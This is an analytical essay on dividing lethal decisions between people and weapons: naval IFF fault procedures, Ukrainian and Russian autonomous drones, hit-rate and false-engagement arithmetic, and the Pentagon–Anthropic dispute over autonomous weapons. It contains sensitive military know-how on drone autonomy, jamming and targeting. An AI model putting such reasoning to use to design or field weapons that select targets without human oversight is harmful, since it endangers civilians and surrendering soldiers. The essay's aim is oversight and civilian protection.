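Someone assessing a weapon in service can begin by asking each operator, just after a change of watch, which sensors and links are unreliable. The answers should match the engineers' fault log. The display should distinguish "no reply" from "IFF unreliable" beside each affected track, so that a new watch doesn't depend on the old one to mention the fault. Engineers ashore should add the software faults they know about. The fault list should contain only faults that could change a track's identity or prevent someone from stopping a shot, because a list of every minor fault would soon go unread.

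The crew needs written rules for what to do when a means of identifying aircraft fails. If the identification friend or foe (IFF) system becomes unreliable, the rules might forbid automatic firing in the area where friendly jets return, and forbid reducing radar coverage for a helicopter until the jets have landed. The rules should name who imposes these limits and who may lift them.

Switching to a more manual mode is not enough by itself, since a person had already made the decision on *Gettysburg*. The crew also has to get new evidence, for example by calling the carrier to ask whether any jets are still in the air. There is no time for that call when a very fast missile is approaching, so commanders who want to keep automatic fire against such missiles could route friendly aircraft away from the sector where the ship may use it.

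Crews have to practise with broken sensors. An instructor could disable the IFF without warning during a change of watch, while real jets are returning, and record how long the crew takes to notice. Some of this practice has to happen at sea with the rest of the group, because simulators are poor at recreating extreme situations. A navy could also require a ship that had spent too little time with its group, for example fewer than 15 of the previous 45 days, to complete such an exercise before taking charge of air defence. The exact number matters less than having someone outside the ship who can enforce it, because a navy short of cruisers will be tempted to make exceptions.

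The procedure for stopping fire needs its own test, timed from a pilot's first call to the moment the ship holds fire or aborts its missile. Anyone who sees a friendly aircraft under attack should be able to start the procedure, including a lawyer or a junior sailor. A false call could let a real missile through, and an enemy might fake a call. Calls should therefore be authenticated where possible and should stop fire only at the disputed track, so that the ship can keep defending itself against the others.

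Finally, reports of near misses have to reach the people who can change the design. An assessor can check this by picking a few reports from the past year and tracing who read each one, what they changed and whether they told the other crews. The Navy's testing process does not guarantee that crews' experience will reach designers. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that Navy policy did not ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently took part in planning tests, and warned that sailors may first learn a new vessel's limits during exercises or deployments. GAO recommended consistent representation, but the Navy did not agree.

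After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the pilot's account spread among squadron mates and then on social media, months before the Navy published its findings. The investigators wrote that the aircrew were upset because they saw no action to prevent a repeat. An assessor who hears about a near miss through colleagues or social media should find out whether the crew had first reported it officially and, if so, who received the report.

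## Changing the division as autonomy improves

The division of work between a person and a weapon may stop being suitable after the weapon enters service, because its software improves or an enemy learns to interfere with it. In Ukraine this has happened quickly. Both sides began with attack drones that a pilot steered until they exploded, and both have since tested drones that choose their own targets. Most of the change came in small steps, each of which transferred some of a person's work to the drone.

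### From steering to searching

The pilot of a first-person-view drone flies it using live video from its camera. As long as the radio link works, the pilot picks the target and can turn away until the last second. Jamming often cuts that link, so engineers on both sides added "last mile" software. With it, the pilot still selects the target, but the drone completes the approach by itself.

A few newer drones also choose what to attack. Some fly to a place an operator has chosen and pick an object there, and others search an area and attack what they find.

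| Arrangement | What a person decides | What the drone decides | Last chance to call off the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted to impact | The target and the approach | Nothing about the target | Impact, if the link holds |
| Completes the approach | The target | How to reach it | Impact, if the link holds; otherwise the moment it fails |
| Chooses an object at a set place | The place and the type of object | Which object to hit | Launch, if there is no link |
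| **Searches an area** | **The area and the type of target** | **Whether anything there is a target, and which to hit** | **Launch, if there is no link** |

The distance at which the drone takes over also matters. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that drones once recognised targets from 300 metres, and later from an average of 1 km in combat and up to 2 km in the best conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres per second would cover 300 metres in 15 seconds and 1 km in 50.

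Having the drone take over earlier helps it get through jamming near the target. But if jamming cuts the link at that moment, nobody can stop the attack for 50 seconds instead of 15. The pilot makes the same decision as before, but it has to stay right for more than three times as long. In 50 seconds, a family car could pull up beside the truck, or the truck's driver could get out and surrender.

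CSIS found that Ukrainian operators could override the autonomous functions. This is a safeguard while the operator has a link to the weapon, but armies bought these functions largely for use when that link is lost.

### What jamming justifies

Jamming is a good reason to let a drone finish an attack on a target that a pilot has chosen, but a weaker reason to let the drone choose the target. A pilot can keep control through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and a drone can reach a fixed target such as a fuel depot by flying to its coordinates. The case for letting a drone search for targets is strongest when the targets move and are beyond the reach of any communications link.

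Greater autonomy could also protect drone pilots, who have become prime targets. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS describes taking people out of direct combat as an "existential necessity" for Ukraine's forces. Keeping a pilot close enough to choose each target can get the pilot killed, and anyone who wants a person to keep that job has to consider that risk.

### What a hit rate measures

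CSIS estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, so a unit might need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS called this a three- to fourfold gain, which is right if the rate started at 20 percent, but from 10 percent the gain would be seven- or eightfold.

The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Both groups know the drones well, but the manufacturers also sell them. Interviews cannot show whether the two kinds of drone faced the same jamming or attacked equally difficult targets. "Success" was also defined fairly loosely, since Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at a precise point. A large improvement is still very plausible, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot halfway to the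 target will usually miss.

The use of such drones has grown. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a tiny share of the nearly two million it built that year. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported for the defence publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of a single American-made model in three months. Most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting.

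Both Hornet claims came from one unnamed defence source. The 10,000 figure is the number of munitions used, not the number of hits, and "AI guidance and targeting" could describe any of the last three arrangements in the table. A Russian security source quoted by the state news agency Tass said that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew pre-programmed routes, while operators still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets. Neither source said how many drones selected their own targets.

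The number of targets alone would not have required Ukraine to hand over that choice, because checking about 110 a day for ten minutes each would take only about 18 hours of work.

A hit rate also gives very little information about false engagements, because it measures how often a drone reaches its target, not whether the target should have been attacked. If pilots launch 100 drones and aim five of them at civilian vehicles they have mistaken for military ones, any strikes on those vehicles count as hits.

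| | Piloted to impact, 15% hit | Drone completes the approach, 75% hit |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles hit, of 95 | 14 | 71 |
| Civilian vehicles hit, of 5 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The pilots choose targets as accurately as before, so one hit in 20 is still a mistake. But if the army keeps launching 100 drones, it hits five times as many civilian vehicles as before. If it launches only enough to destroy the same number of military vehicles, it hits no more civilian vehicles than before, and fewer stray drones come down elsewhere.

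The hit rate is even less informative for a drone that searches for targets. A drone that dived at every vehicle it saw, including tractors, could have a hit rate of 80 percent.

### The ten-drone test

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which they looked for targets in a set area and attacked them. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the drones had no communications link and sent back no video. Piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

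Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in the story. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which would need a person only at the last step.

Even if the account is accurate, it is poor evidence that such drones work well. The reported targets were two soldiers and a truck, so most of the ten drones are unaccounted for unless several hit the same target. Nobody was watching the drones, so it is not known what else they attacked. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that it is unclear how the drones compared with human pilots.

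Kokhanovskyy also said that "everything it sees will be killed". Taken literally, this means that the drones did not distinguish targets from non-targets, and that safety depended entirely on choosing an area with no civilians or Ukrainian troops in it. Relying on the choice of area may have been reasonable on a stretch of the front line, but it would not have protected a medic or a soldier trying to surrender.

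Ukraine officially says it does not field weapons that select and engage targets without a person, but published accounts differ on what its rule prohibits. In one, Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which would rule out the last-mile guidance its forces use widely. In another, it prohibits only fully autonomous targeting of people at that stage. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, so either interpretation is possible.

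A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems in which people always made the key decisions. But in July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes on occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). People therefore seem to have more oversight of Ukraine's ordinary operations than of its experiments.

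### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One exploded and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In August the New York Times reported that AI had guided that drone without a pilot (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). According to the report, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

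The deaths are not in doubt, and there is good evidence that Russia has been testing drones of this kind. Reporters photographed small Nvidia computers inside two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Ukrainian investigators say the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that about six flew together on 6 July without sending radio signals.

The evidence that the fatal drone chose its own target is weaker. A missing antenna rules out radio control, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The software is better evidence, though it depends on the word of one side in the war. Ukrainian officials say that the software was unencrypted, so they could read it, and that it showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not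 appear in the report.

The drone's target selection may not have caused their deaths, because the drone hit a wall on its way to the gas station and exploded there. Better target recognition would not have prevented that, and if the drone had reached the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. Russian operators had also chosen to attack a civilian gas station. Local air defence officials say that Russia has repeatedly aimed these drones at pumps and propane tanks. Autonomy removed a pilot who could have seen people running and turned away, although a pilot willing to attack a gas station might have carried on.

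Even the label "fully autonomous" is open to dispute here. Under the US definitions, a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one chosen gas station are a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) argues in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the law will struggle to hold anyone responsible because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That understates what they decided, because someone chose to send an explosive to a civilian gas station, and a court would not need to understand the software to judge that choice. The argument is stronger for a drone that searches an area, because the people who launch it may make a lawful choice without knowing what it will hit.

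### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American dispute over fully autonomous weapons has centred on a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic and three other AI companies agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

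*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) set out Anthropic's position on 26 February. Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote of the "existential importance of using AI to defend the United States" and noted that the military already used Anthropic's models for work such as intelligence analysis. But on the two exceptions, he wrote, "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". The company says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

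Within a week, the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that the military needs full access to any model built into its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Defense Secretary Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations.

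The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic mainly argues that a machine should not yet do this job, while the government mainly argues that a supplier should not decide which jobs a machine does. Both have a point. A model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation is a hazard, so any restriction has to be settled and tested before the mission. But a buyer's authority over a weapon doesn't make the weapon reliable. Only error rates for a particular system in particular conditions could show that it is reliable, and general statements about "AI" from either side can't replace them.

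The dispute also has little bearing on drones like Ukraine's. These run small models on cheap chips, so a company that withholds a large language model does not stop anyone from building them.

The courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of them, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and blocked the bans on agencies and contractors. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record supporting its actions "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained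 models shutting down unexpectedly.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court probably would. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, had already reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

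None of these rulings settles when a weapon may choose its own targets. Military doctrine, the written guidance on how forces fight, would be a better place to settle that than a supplier's contract. US forces say that people made the final decisions when they used AI tools in the war with Iran, but Directive 3000.09 does not require that practice. Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that the Pentagon should issue a doctrinal memorandum specifying when commanders may and may not take people out of the loop.

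### A procedure for moving a function

Suppose an army's pilots look for enemy rocket launchers on video and mark each one for attack, and the army wants its drones to find and choose the launchers instead. It could make the change in five steps:

1. **Name the function.** "More autonomy" is too vague to test. The function here is "decide that a vehicle in the assigned area is an enemy launcher". Flying there and completing the approach are separate functions, which the army may have automated already.
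2. **Show the error rates inside the operating envelope.** The envelope is the set of places, times, target types and conditions in which the army has tested the drone and allows it to act. The army measures missed launchers and false engagements there, for the pilots and for the drone. Results from dry fields in summer do not cover snow.
3. **Write down what people still decide.** An officer might choose the area, the time limit and the number of drones, and confirm shortly before launch that civilians have left. The record should also state the last moment at which anyone can call the drone back.
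4. **Redo the hazard analysis, the tests and the approval.** Removing the pilot's "stop" command creates hazards that the old analysis did not contain, such as a refugee column entering the area after launch. The change also needs a new approval under the rules for modified weapons.
5. **Set a condition for moving the function back.** The army does this before the first mission and names who can act on it.

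In the second step, the drone needs a lower false engagement rate than the pilots because it may examine many more civilian vehicles per flight. Suppose both would attack 1 in 200 of the civilian vehicles they examine. A pilot sent to a reported launcher might examine two on a flight, with about a 1 percent chance of a mistaken attack. A drone searching a wide area might examine 20 before it finds a launcher, with almost a 10 percent chance. To be as safe per flight as the pilot, the drone would have to attack no more than about 1 in 2,000, and showing that would take about 6,000 trials without a mistaken attack.

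The last step is harder to carry out than to write down. The army might return the choice to pilots after any confirmed strike on a civilian vehicle, or when the enemy starts using a new decoy. Any commander should be able to suspend the drone's authority, but only the officials who approved that authority should be able to restore it.

Someone also has to notice that the condition has been met. A drone with no link may leave no video or operator's log. Suppose drones make 300 strikes, three hit civilian vehicles, and the army inspects 30 of the strikes at random. It has about a 73 percent chance of missing all three mistakes. Sending a second drone to film every strike would cost more, but if the army can't inspect the strikes, it can't tell whether the condition has been met, and the function should stay with the pilots.

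### Drift through small upgrades

An army can also shift a function from people to machines without deciding to. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes a $50 million Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI "strike kits", at roughly $1,500 each. Each kit contains a small computer, a camera and a radio, and lets a commercial drone follow a moving target. Much of what the drone can do then depends on its software.

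A drone that completes its approach to a truck chosen by a pilot might receive four updates. The first lets it take over from 1 km away instead of 300 metres. The second lets it find the truck again after losing sight of it behind a barn. The third lets it accept a truck that looks slightly different, in case the crew has added camouflage, and the fourth lets it switch to another truck of the same model if the first has gone. Each update fixes a problem that pilots have complained about. After the fourth, the pilot's choice only determines the type of truck, and the drone selects which truck of that type to attack.

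Rules that require a new approval only for a substantial change may not cover a series of smaller ones. Mako argues that armed forces built their rules around equipment that stays the same after they buy it, while a software update can expand what a weapon does within a week. He also expects commanders under pressure to treat such changes as normal before any policy allows them.

Error rates can drift too. If each of eight updates raises the false engagement rate by a tenth, the rate more than doubles, although ordinary testing would be very unlikely to detect any single increase. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one that officials approved, not with the one before it. They should also check whether a person still chooses the particular object after each update, and how much time that person has to stop the attack. In the example, the first update changes the time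 available to stop the attack, and the fourth changes whether a person chooses the object.

### Losing the skill to take a function back

Moving a function back to people works only if they can still perform it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas learning to pilot a drone used to take extensive flight hours. The shorter training helps an army short of people and time. But many new operators may never have flown a drone to its target by hand, and those who haven't can't simply switch to manual control if a new decoy or a fault makes the software useless.

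Ukrainian training schools still teach both manual and assisted flying, according to CSIS. It is much less clear how quickly pilots lose the manual skill, since a short course shows only that they need less of it to begin with. A unit could find out by having some of its pilots fly by hand every month and comparing their results with earlier ones. If the results fall too far, the unit can no longer use manual flying as a fallback, and approval of the system should not depend on it.

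Choosing targets is probably a more important skill to protect than steering. When the drone completes the approach itself, the operator still has to choose the target, and half an hour of training is very little time to learn to tell a military truck from a farmer's. An army that shortens its flying course could use some of the time saved to teach operators to recognise vehicles, including civilian ones.

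### Changing the division in flight

The division of work between pilot and drone can also change during a mission, most often when the drone loses its link to the pilot. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it will then break off, continue to the target the pilot chose, or start searching for a target by itself.

Under the last option, a drone begins to choose targets whenever it loses contact, so an enemy with a jammer can decide when the pilot stops choosing. A safer rule is that losing the link may reduce what a drone is allowed to do but never add to it. The drone may finish an attack on a truck the pilot has marked, within a set number of seconds, but it may not pick another target. This rule will waste some drones. An army that finds the loss unacceptable can approve, before launch, a mission in which the drone searches for its own targets, since an officer then has time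 to check who is in the area.

The video link may also return during the approach. Suppose the drone took control 1 km from the truck and the link returns at 100 metres. At 20 metres per second, the pilot has five seconds before impact. Drivers taking back control of automated cars needed about seven seconds to understand the scene around them. The pilot could press "abort" in five seconds, but would probably be guessing. If the drone can survive the delay, designers could have it circle once when the link returns so that the pilot has time to look before it dives.
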